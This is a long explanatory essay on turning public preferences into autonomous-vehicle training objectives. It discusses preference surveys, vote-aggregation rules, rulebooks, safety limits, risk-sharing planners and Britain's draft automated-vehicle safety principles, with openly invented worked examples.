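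A second argument is that everyday driving also distributes harm, though in smaller amounts. A car that keeps a little farther from lorries and a little closer to cyclists will probably never face a dilemma, but over a billion miles this positioning affects who is injured. Simplified dilemmas are also useful because researchers can change one feature at a time to see which features people care about.

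These arguments justify asking the public how risk should be shared, but not using the Moral Machine's answers as weights. We can't infer from someone's choice to save two pedestrians rather than one passenger how long they think a passenger should wait so that the car doesn't frighten a cyclist. Researchers could ask about that directly in a survey with ordinary scenes and realistic odds, and still reach many people.

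### From paired choices to weights

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to turn raters' comparisons into rewards, can do the same for the public's. Solved for the difference in reward between two drives, it becomes

R(A) − R(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

Suppose 100 residents compare two passes that differ only in clearance, and 88 choose 1.5 metres over one metre. The difference in reward is ln(88/12), or about 2. They then compare two trips that differ only in duration, and 73 choose the one that is 20 seconds shorter. This difference in reward is ln(73/27), or about 1. So for this group half a metre of clearance is worth about 40 seconds, or eight seconds for every 10 centimetres if each centimetre counts the same.

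An engineer can use that number in a reward. The invented reward for the narrow street gives one point for each second saved, so the designer would deduct eight points for every 10 centimetres of clearance below 1.5 metres. Passing the cyclist at one metre would earn 20 points and lose 40, so the policy would learn to wait.

A third question can check the result. If the values people place on clearance and time simply add, about 73 of the 100 residents should choose a pass that leaves 1.5 metres over one that leaves 1 metre but is 20 seconds quicker. If only 50 do, people are not weighing clearance and time that way, and the designer shouldn't use the weight yet.

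The model estimates how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose. If all 100 residents mildly prefer the wider pass, the formula gives an infinite difference, just as it would if they were all terrified of the narrow one. Questions that nearly everyone answers the same way are therefore of little use for setting weights. The organisers need to vary the clearance and the delay until residents disagree.

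Gros, Kester and colleagues used a closely related method, the discrete choice experiment, in *Modelling Societal Preferences for Automated Vehicle Behaviour with Ethical Goal Functions*. In this method, people choose between options described by their attributes, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate the weight of each attribute. Their subjects were 89 Dutch university students. The six attributes were physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings", the idea that people who have had less of a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to protection.

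The result is an ethical goal function, which Reed Mobility (2023), a British transport consultancy, describes as a mathematical statement of what society expects. The students' function correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices held back from the analysis. Some of the errors may reflect disagreement among the students rather than a bad model. If 64% of people choose one option and 36% the other, no single set of weights can predict more than 64% of their answers to that question.

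### A reward model built by conversation

Blair and colleagues used a chat program to try to capture each person's values separately. The program first shows the user a few very different examples of behaviour and asks for a judgement on each, with an explanation of one to three sentences. A language model then guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider, and the user can revise their answers in response. Finally, the program asks about the example it can classify with the least confidence, and the language model uses the whole conversation to label new examples as acceptable or not.

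Blair and colleagues tested the system on Moral Machine dilemmas with nine people from their university, aged 18 to 33. Each person also labelled the same 50 dilemmas without its help. The participants' agreement with one another was 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. On 20 of the dilemmas, each person's reward model matched that person's own choices 65% of the time on average. A simpler version, which used only the first explanations and skipped the reflective dialogue, matched them 53% of the time.

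But ordinary labelling did better still. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels was right 79% of the time, and a single network trained on everyone's labels was right 77% of the time. Participants needed about 12 minutes to label 50 dilemmas, so 30 labels would take about seven minutes, compared with 18 for the conversation. The networks had an advantage, though, because they received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. When they were given pictures instead, the personal networks' accuracy fell to 67%.

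In a second experiment, 21 people judged whether a character in a simple farming game behaved respectfully, and this time the conversations were worth the extra effort. Agreement was lower, at 0.34, and participants used 12 different features to judge respect. The conversational models scored 68%, the personal networks 59% and the pooled network 48%, no better than guessing. Pooling worked when people broadly agreed, but not when they meant different things by the same word. "Acceptable overtaking" may be more like respect than like a crash dilemma, but Blair and colleagues didn't test everyday driving.

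Several participants in the farming game changed their idea of respect after reading the program's suggestions. The suggestions may have helped them work out their own views or given them views they didn't already hold. A developer who uses this method should save participants' answers from before and after each suggestion, so that an auditor can see which way the program tends to shift people's views. Blair and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward models.

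### Pedestrians who adjusted a reward

An experiment at the University of Warwick connected people's judgements to a trained policy. In a simple computer game, 124 students used a keyboard to steer a pedestrian across a road while a car approached. After each encounter, they rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe).

The car's reward had a term for each of these aspects. It earned more for going faster, being nearer its destination and turning less. A rating near zero left its term unchanged, while higher or lower ratings changed the shape of the term's curve. The researchers had trained a policy in advance for each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings, so the next car a student met could reflect the student's latest ratings. Each student had 50 encounters in up to half an hour, and the car went back to its original reward after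 every ten.

Over the first ten encounters, the median rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66, a statistically significant improvement that still left the car on the unsafe side of zero. Ratings for speed hardly changed, and later rounds brought little further progress. Ratings of a comparison car with a fixed reward stayed level from one set of ten to the next, which suggests that the students weren't just becoming more generous. When a person drove the car, the median was 1.67, but the researchers had only partly trained the learned policies, which may explain part of the gap.

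The students had some influence on the reward, but it was narrow. None of the three terms measured the distance between the car and the pedestrian, so students couldn't use their ratings to ask for more room. The speed term always increased as the car went faster, whatever the shape of its curve, so a student who thought the car too fast couldn't make the reward favour slower driving. The researchers had taken the terms from an earlier pilot experiment in which people also judged the car's behaviour, but a pedestrian designing the reward from scratch would probably have begun with distance.

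### How consultations go wrong

The three studies that produced numbers all recruited through universities: 89 students in the Netherlands, nine people at Waterloo in Canada and 124 students at Warwick. That is normal for testing a method, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to Dutch culture. But a company that copied the weights would be training its cars on the preferences of young people in higher education. Statistical adjustment can correct for having too few older people in a sample, but it can't supply the views of a group that nobody recruited.

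**The developer writes the question**, and the wording will probably affect the answers. The same moment can be described as "Should the car hold up six drivers to stay behind a cyclist?" or "Should the car squeeze past a cyclist to save 20 seconds?" Answers also depend on the respondent's perspective. Suryana and colleagues mention a study in which participants favoured automated vehicles that protect their occupants at all costs, a policy that is easier to support as an occupant. To limit these effects, the organisers can let cyclists and passengers write some of the options, give different wordings to random halves of the sample, and publish both results.

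**People may not act as they answer.** One of Millar and colleagues' participants pointed out that what people say is important may differ from what they do. In the well-known research by Rahwan that Ito described, people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but said they would rather buy one that protected them. That research compared two kinds of answer rather than answers with actions. The Warwick researchers could compare answers with actions because their students both rated the car and walked in front of it. They found no sign that students who rated a car as safe behaved as if it were dangerous, or the reverse.

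When people's words and actions differ, their actions aren't necessarily the better guide. If a cyclist rides to work every day even though vehicles pass her at 90 centimetres, that shows she needs to get to work, but not that she thinks 90 centimetres is enough. A developer can observe behaviour to learn what people put up with, and ask them questions to learn what they would choose if they had the power to. The developer should record which kind of evidence supports each weight.

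A company can run an excellent consultation and publish a report on it but change nothing, because it had already finalized the reward function. The people who took part may be less willing to help next time.

### Which line changed because of the input

The test of influence is to ask the developer which line of the training objective is different because of what people said. The line might be a new attribute, a different weight, a rule that used to be a penalty, or a change in the instructions to professional raters. By this test, most of the studies above are preparation:

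| Study | What people's input produced | What changed in a driving objective |
|---|---|---|
| Suryana and colleagues | 13 categories of reasons | Nothing yet |
| Millar and colleagues | Lists of values, conflicts and possible solutions | Nothing yet |
| Gros and colleagues | Weights for six attributes | Nothing yet, but they propose a continuing process for using such weights |
| Blair and colleagues | A reward model for each person | Nothing yet, because they trained no policy |
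| Warwick experiment | Safety ratings from pedestrians | The shape of three reward terms |

A changed line is necessary but not enough, because the car may still drive the same way. With the original penalty of one point per 10 centimetres, squeezing past on the narrow street earned 20 points and lost 5. If cyclists complain and the developer triples the penalty, the pass loses 15 points but still scores higher than waiting, so the car squeezes past as before. The policy learns to wait only if the penalty exceeds four points per 10 centimetres.

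*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports similar jumps in an overtaking scenario, where small shifts in the weight given to each person's reasons could change which trajectory ranked best. An auditor should therefore ask for two policies, one trained with the public's input and one without, and compare how they drive past the same cyclists.

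Sometimes an objective stays the same after a consultation because it already matched what people wanted. To make that claim believable, the developer can write down beforehand what each possible result would change, for example that the clearance penalty will rise if more than half of the cyclists reject the current passing distance. If the developer has good grounds for refusing a request, the record should state them, so that cyclists who asked for two metres of clearance can see whether the street was too narrow or the passenger would have had to wait too long.

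## Combining conflicting views and writing them into the system

Even a well-run consultation can end in disagreement. If passengers want a car to hurry and disabled pedestrians want it to slow down, someone has to choose a rule for combining their answers, and then a mathematical form for the result. Either choice can change how the car drives, even when people's views stay the same.

### Four ways to count the same opinions

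Imagine that a town asks how driverless cars should pass people on a narrow shopping street. Passengers make up 45% of those affected, cyclists 30% and disabled pedestrians 25%. Each group scores three ways of passing from 0 to 10:

| Group | Fast | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers (45%) | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Cyclists (30%) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Disabled pedestrians (25%) | 0 | 5 | 9 |

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns differing views like these into one decision. Four plausible rules give three different answers:

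| Aggregation rule | Fast | Moderate | Slow | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by population | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.25 | Moderate |
| Lowest score from any group | 0 | 5 | 2 | Moderate |
| Share of first choices | 45% | 0% | 55% | Slow |
| Average, weighted by customers (80, 10, 10) | 8.2 | 6.7 | 3.2 | Fast |

The population average favours the moderate pass because slowing down further would lower passengers' scores by five points and raise cyclists' scores by only one. First-choice voting ignores the size of these differences, so the cyclists' mild preference for the slow pass counts as much as the passengers' strong dislike of it.

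A company could unintentionally weight by customers, for example by surveying the users of its app. Each passenger then counts more than four times as much as each disabled pedestrian. If the other two groups keep their relative sizes, the fast pass wins when passengers have more than about 60% of the weight.

Averaging also relies on a point meaning the same to everyone. If passengers give more extreme scores than the others do, and their scores should be halved to correct for this, the slow pass wins by 4.8 to 4.6. We can't calculate whether a passenger's 10 for saving 20 seconds is worth as much as a cyclist's 10 for a pass that isn't frightening.

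People can also exaggerate their ratings. If the cyclists gave the moderate pass 0 instead of 6, its average would fall to 4.4 and their favourite, the slow pass, would win. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest using the median for ratings, because nobody can pull it closer to their own true rating by exaggerating. In the town, however, the median is 7 for the slow pass and 6 for the moderate one, so using the median would make the slow pass win even if nobody exaggerated.

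### How a learned reward settles disagreements

Developers who train on comparisons may never choose a rule for combining conflicting judgments, but the training formula applies one anyway. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when people who disagree supply the comparisons for a Bradley-Terry reward model. The survey is about language models, but developers use the Bradley-Terry formula for driving too.

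With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for each option, the model ranks options by Borda score, a voting measure from the 18th century. An option's Borda score is its average win rate, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option equals the real one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

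In the town, the slow pass wins 55% of its comparisons, the moderate pass 50% and the fast pass 45%. A reward learned from these comparisons therefore ranks the slow pass first, although the moderate pass came first on the population average.

The result also depends on which options people see. Suppose the software generates a second fast pass, five centimetres closer than the first, which everyone considers slightly worse. The original fast pass wins every comparison with its near-copy and 45% of the others, so its average win rate rises to 63%. The slow pass stays at 55%. The reward now ranks the original fast pass first, even though nobody has changed their opinion of the original three options.

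First-choice voting has a similar weakness. If the software splits the slow pass into two versions, and cyclists choose one while disabled pedestrians choose the other, the fast pass wins with 45% of the vote. This matters in driving because trajectory generators can easily produce many near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options in crowded regions, but someone still has to decide how similar two options must be to count as near-copies. For a cyclist, five centimetres of clearance might matter more than a small change in speed.

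Pooling comparisons can also hide strong disagreement, as with the two raters who always disagreed about a close pass. According to Halpern and colleagues, a developer who keeps each person's answers together can identify the different types of people in the population from only two comparisons per person, under certain assumptions about how people choose.

### What the impossibility results show

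People sometimes cite Arrow's theorem, a result from the 1950s, as proof that no fair way of combining preferences exists. The theorem is narrower than that. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and it sets these conditions:

- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- The collective ranking is complete and consistent, so it has no cycles.
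- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on any third option.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all four conditions. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual response is to relax the last condition, the one the extra fast pass broke. The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad, or that developers might as well ignore the public. It also doesn't cover averaging scores, which uses more information than rankings but requires different people's scores to be comparable.

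Even sensible rules can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

The Borda count elects C, and ranked pairs elects B. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices, elects A. The majorities form a cycle in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another.

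One response to a cycle is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative does better on average. Halpern and colleagues call this a maximal lottery. For these ballots, it would select A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Random choice suits a car poorly, though it may suit a chatbot answering a controversial question. A cyclist whom the car passes closely isn't compensated when it gives another cyclist more room, and random behaviour would make the car harder to predict.

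A second theorem, by Gibbard and Satterthwaite, shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. People can still be asked for their preferences, but the theorem is a reason to test how easily a small group could change the result by exaggerating.

The most useful proposal for an auditor is to make aggregation a separate step. Conitzer and colleagues suggest asking several people to rank the same options and combining their rankings with an explicit rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, a developer could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate each option, then combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. An auditor could then substitute another rule and see whether the car drives differently. The second method needs care because a model trained on data from only ten wheelchair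 users may make wrong predictions about other wheelchair users with high confidence.

### Weighted sums

After the town has settled on its priorities, an engineer has to write them in a form that software can use. Reward functions are usually weighted sums, which are easy to train on but give a small group little protection. If the ratio of passengers to cyclists stays the same, disabled pedestrians need about 39% of the total weight for the slow pass to score higher than the moderate one, but they have 25%. Even if their weight is raised, enough extra passengers can outweigh them again.

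Fitting the weights to public comparisons can also produce a reward that ranks B above A even if everyone prefers A. Halpern and colleagues report that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the fit can get a unanimous judgement wrong in order to match others that are more numerous or involve larger differences. For example, thousands of comparisons about journey time could determine the weights, and the reward could then rank two passes that differ mainly in clearance in the opposite order to the one everyone prefers.

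The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are in driving. A developer can look for them by setting aside the pairs on which everyone agreed and checking whether the fitted reward ranks those pairs the way everyone did.

### Ranked rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe an alternative they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one.

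When rules are ranked, no amount of comfort can make up for breaking a safety rule ranked above it. This protects a small group well if its interests are near the top. The designers also consider what the car should do when it has to break a rule. For instance, they measure violations of a rule against hitting people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so a car that can't avoid a collision will still try to slow down.

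In one experiment, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the order was reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close. Leaving the two rules unranked would have allowed either behavior, so an auditor should look for unranked pairs of rules as well as badly ranked ones.

Both versions of the rulebook ranked getting past the obstacle above keeping clearance and staying in the lane. That makes sense for a parked car, but if the obstacle were a slow cyclist, the same ranking would not allow the car to wait behind, however little room there was to pass.

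Ranking can also favour the company by reducing its blame for a collision, even when the impact is harder. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When the rulebook ranked at-fault collisions as worse than collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed.

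Under a strict ranking, even the smallest breach of a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If clearance outranks journey time and the threshold is 1.5 metres, the car will wait indefinitely rather than pass a cyclist at 1.49 metres. The threshold therefore determines the compromise between cyclists and passengers. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some thresholds, including minimum clearance, from data so that the car adapts to local driving, but the car could then learn to pass as closely as local drivers do.

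Groups that are considered late are also harder to accommodate, because a new rule is certain to preserve the existing order only if it goes at the bottom, where it can do little more than break ties. If a developer discovers after launch that the rulebook overlooked wheelchair users, somebody has to reopen the ranking. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules in their production system and estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore fully would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. They argue that the rules on safety and liability should come from national and global regulation after public discussion, and that "it should not be up to engineers" to choose them.

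### Hard limits

A hard limit removes some options before the car compares the rest. This helps small groups because the limit doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. If the rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance, a single cyclist gets 1.5 metres, no matter how many passengers are in a hurry.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in 2017, is a well-known set of such limits. As Stanford HAI's interview with Gerdes explains, its rules keep a certain distance around the car, such that there would be no collisions if everyone followed them. The minimum following distance is

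d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than b₂. The first three terms add up how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

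Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with a response time of one second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, then

d = 20 + 1 + 22²/8 − 20²/16 = 56.5 metres

If the developer assumes 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls from 60.5 to 40.3 and the gap shrinks by about 20 metres, to 36.3 metres.

The mathematics is sound whichever braking figure is assumed, but the guarantee holds only if the car can brake at least that hard. If the car keeps the 36.3-metre gap but brakes at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, in the worst case it would hit the stationary car in front at about 28 mph. Assuming a higher figure lets more cars use the road and saves passengers time, so choosing the figure is partly a decision about how much risk to impose on the people ahead.

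A limit helps only the people it was written for, and it doesn't rank the options that meet it. Under a 1.5-metre minimum, passing a frightened child at 1.5 metres is as acceptable as passing at two metres, even when the road is empty. Limits can also conflict, leaving the car with no permitted option. Gerdes points out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety doesn't explicitly cover unavoidable collisions, but the car would still do something in one, whether or not anyone had planned it.

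The approach Gerdes's team developed with Ford derives similar margins from the legal duty of care. The car may break a traffic rule only when necessary to avoid a collision. It may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist if nobody is coming, but apparently not just to save the passenger 20 seconds. If someone else causes a dangerous situation, the car must do all it can to avoid hitting that person without endangering anyone uninvolved.

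### Sharing risk explicitly

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner designed to calculate the risk to each road user and share it fairly. For every candidate trajectory, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the estimated harm. The harm estimate uses mass, speed, angle and area of impact, and by design excludes age and sex. It is calculated differently for people inside vehicles than for pedestrians and cyclists.

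The planner first applies a limit, the maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist exceeds it and staying behind doesn't, the car stays behind. It then gives each remaining trajectory a risk cost, which it adds to the costs of delay and discomfort:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
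- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
- J_R is a discount on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

The preprint prints J_B in place of J_R at the end of the formula, but its explanation makes clear which is meant.

An example with invented numbers shows how the equality term helps a cyclist. Squeezing past carries a risk of 6 for the cyclist and 1 for the passenger, while passing wide carries a risk of 4 for each. Squeezing past has the lower average risk (3.5 against 4), but the equality term adds the difference between the two people's risks. With equal weights on average risk and equality, squeezing past scores 3.5 + 5 = 8.5 and passing wide scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the car passes wide.

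But the equality term can also lead the system to choose a manoeuvre that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose a third manoeuvre leaves the cyclist's risk at 6 and raises the passenger's from 1 to 3. Its cost is 4.5 + 3 = 7.5, compared with 8.5 for squeezing past, so the formula ranks it higher. An auditor should test for this by raising one person's risk, holding everyone else's constant, and checking that the total cost goes up.

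Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which didn't consider risk at all. They ran each in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights on the principles. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, and the 100 highest risks to the car were about the same. But in the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under both planners, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crashes and inaccuracies in the risk model. So the ethical planner reduced the risks it calculated, but the evidence that it would reduce injuries to pedestrians and cyclists is weak.

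Geisslinger and colleagues didn't test the responsibility discount, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car. It is also the term most likely to harm a minority. The planner would give less weight to the risk to someone who breaks a traffic rule, partly to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. It might apply the same discount to a wheelchair user forced into the road by a blocked pavement as to someone showing off. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one running for their life. Gerdes's duty of care avoids this problem, because it requires the car to make the same effort to protect someone who has broken the rules.

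Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, note that the planner started a debate in which critics argued that some of its principles can conflict. They also object that it measures everyone's risk using only what the car knows. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in may know that the gap is safe, but the other driver has no warning.

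One planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about what the car will do. It was tested in 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, merges and a motorway. Compared with a version that considered only the car's own risk, a version that balanced all perspectives raised the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered other road users' risk cost by 8.4% to 22.3%. At the T-junctions, it covered only about 1% less distance. A version that considered only other people's risk did worst overall, because it exposed the car to much more danger.

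These figures are limited because the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, and those road users didn't respond to the car. The balanced cost also averages the risk over everyone nearby, so a cyclist among nine cars gets only a tenth of the weight given to other people's interests. The planner includes the cyclist's point of view, but it has no term that stops many small gains from outweighing a large risk to one person.

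### Priorities that depend on the trip

The right balance may change from one trip to the next. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), Rakow and colleagues propose adding value priorities to a system's operational design domain (the conditions it can handle). The result would be a value-aligned operational design domain.

Some priorities would stay fixed, such as safety over comfort, while others would vary with the trip. Punctuality might rank above saving fuel on the way to an important meeting and below it on a leisure trip. Where neither value clearly comes first, the car could refer the decision to a higher authority, such as the passenger or the fleet's operator. Designers would find out where such rules are needed by working through scenarios in which values conflict.

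The article proposes this design but reports no test of it. The fuel example works because the passenger bears most of the consequences. If punctuality conflicts with leaving a cyclist enough room, asking the passenger gives the decision to the person who gains from a close pass. There may also be no time to ask. A sensible version would list the values the passenger can reorder and exclude other people's safety.

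### A dial for other people's interests

Some designs reduce the whole balance between the car and other road users to a single number. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, does this for systems that learn from a mixture of pushy and considerate drivers. Standard methods may copy either style, or something in between, without the designer choosing. Koev's method adds a target that pulls the learned reward towards a chosen style:

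R = cos(α) × own reward + sin(α) × social reward

When the angle α is 0°, the target counts only the car's own progress and safety, and at 90° it counts only the car's effect on others. An auditor can later estimate α from the car's behaviour and compare it with the declared value.

Koev tested three settings at a simulated junction:

| Setting | Drives ending in a collision | Drives reaching the destination |
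|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 29% | 55% |
| Prosocial | 23% | 46% |
| Altruistic | 11% | 1% |

The dial clearly changes behaviour, but a higher setting isn't simply safer. The egoistic and prosocial cars both had about one collision for every two completed trips, which means much of the apparent gain in safety came with finishing fewer trips. The altruistic car mostly failed to reach its destination. None of the three would be fit for a real road, and the drivers they learned from were simulated too.

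The number on the dial also doesn't show who counts as "other people". Koev's social reward covers only other vehicles, and Koev calls the omission of pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users a serious gap. The reward for giving way also grows with the number of vehicles nearby, so even if a developer added pedestrians on the same terms, the car would get a larger reward for yielding to three cars than to one person in a wheelchair.

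### Who should set it

Geisslinger and colleagues think that countries, cultures and even individuals may want different ethical settings, and they call user choice an important requirement. There is a good case for local variation because traffic law, street widths and driving cultures differ. A shared setting could also spread one country's mistakes to everyone. Censi and colleagues allow for regional differences by having each region add its own rules to an international rulebook.

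Personal settings are much harder to defend when they affect people outside the car, who have no say in them. Koev also expects commercial pressure towards egoistic settings, for example from a delivery company with tight schedules or a manufacturer selling an aggressive "sport" mode. Considerate cars might also lose out if egoistic cars learn that the considerate ones always give way.

Conitzer and colleagues compare disagreement over AI systems to a group choosing a restaurant, where splitting up is sometimes better than forcing a minority to eat somewhere they hate. Road users can't split up in this way. A cyclist meets every company's cars on the same street and can't see which setting each passenger has chosen. With a single public setting, the cyclist would know what to expect from every car.

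These arguments support a common public minimum standard for any driving behavior that moves risk onto other people, including clearance, following distance and yielding. Local authorities could adapt the standard to their streets, provided they consult the people most exposed to the risk there and publish the effect on each group. Passengers could still choose the route, the temperature and how gently the car accelerates.

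They might also be allowed to ask for more caution than the minimum, but within limits, because a car as reluctant to move as Koev's altruistic one would block the junction for buses, ambulances and cyclists.

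## Holding the objective to a public standard

A developer can consult cyclists without changing the reward function, but a law is harder to ignore because a government can keep the cars off the road. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a "self-driving test", which requires that a vehicle be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can do so.

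In June 2026 the government published a draft of the statement in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and it took comments until 9 September. The statement was still a draft in October. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department now has to analyse the responses, and Parliament has to approve the final text. The department expects the wider framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

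The principles don't bind anyone yet. Uber and Wayve have offered rides in self-driving taxis in London since 3 September, but with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

Once the statement takes effect, ministers will use it both to decide whether to authorise a vehicle and to assess the whole fleet each year. The department suggests that the regulator might also use it when deciding whether to investigate an incident or punish a company.

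### The careful and competent driver

The Act gives the principles two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The draft sets the standard at being as safe as such drivers, which is the lowest level the Act allows.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver. The second would have made something like the at-fault count law. The people they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else. In a later government consultation, 56% supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it.

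The department argues that this standard is higher than average because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that such driving makes up 10% of all miles and causes 40% of crashes. Everyone else then has 60% of the crashes over 90% of the miles, so a fleet that matched them would have a third fewer crashes per mile than human drivers as a whole. The Gain and Guard rule would require 90% fewer. How strict the department's standard is therefore depends on how much danger bad drivers cause today and on who counts as careful.

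In six public workshops that the department commissioned, participants often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. They accepted it more readily once they understood that it meant better than average, and they described it in terms of behaviour, not crash rates. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Assessors could then compare the car with a real group of people.

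### Three principles and one cyclist

The draft contains ten principles, and three of them bear most directly on the problems with training objectives.

Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve road safety for everyone while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The invented fleet that cut total injuries from 100 to 44 also raised injuries to child pedestrians from 20 to 24. A regulator could call that rise disproportionate because other people's injuries fell. The company could reply that four extra injuries are in proportion to 60 fewer elsewhere. In its commentary, the department is stricter, writing that the overall improvement shouldn't come at the expense of any group's safety. Deleting "disproportionate" from the principle would make it match the commentary, and the fleet would then fail.

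The fleet would fail, though, only if children on foot counted as a separate group. If all pedestrians were counted together, it would show an improvement. The draft doesn't list the groups, so the regulator or the company will have to.

**Vulnerable road users.** Under Principle 7, vehicles should "interact safely with all road users". The principle appears in two versions: the department's commentary singles out "vulnerable road users", while the draft statement singles out those "most at risk in the event of a collision". The second version covers how badly a collision would hurt someone but not how likely the collision is, which matters for a wheelchair user whom the car's detector often misses.

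Under both versions, the car should be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists, children, older adults and disabled people, among others. A pass that frightens someone without touching them is arguably inconsiderate, but the principle gives no distance. Principle 1 is more useful because it says vehicles should follow the Highway Code as well as traffic law. The Code's advice to leave a cyclist 1.5 metres would therefore count when ministers decide whether to authorise a car. On the narrow street, NAVSIM's extended score ranks squeezing past with less than a metre of space highest, but doing so would count against the car's authorisation. It is unclear how many such passes would fail a vehicle, since the Act only requires ministers to have "particular regard" to the principles.

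Under Principle 10, data used for comparisons with human drivers should come from comparable places and be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This would stop a company from claiming its car is safe because it compares well with drunk drivers or with driving on American motorways. But the wording covers data for judging whether a vehicle travels safely, and doesn't clearly cover the demonstrations the vehicle learned from. A company could train mostly on foreign roads and then compare the result with British drivers, so an auditor should ask about both sets of data.

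The phrase "follow traffic rules" also needs a definition. If it includes the Highway Code's advice, drivers who pass cyclists at 90 centimetres are excluded from the comparison, which raises the standard. If it means only the law, some of those drivers may still be included.

### Who wanted which words changed

The department had asked for evidence in 2025, before it wrote the draft. A companion document with the same main title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses. They came from 15 individuals and 65 organisations, including 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers, seven developers or manufacturers and seven trade bodies. No disability group responded. Of the 59 respondents who answered a question about equality and fairness, 85% wanted a principle on it. The department presents Principle 6 as its response, although no principle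 in the draft has that name.

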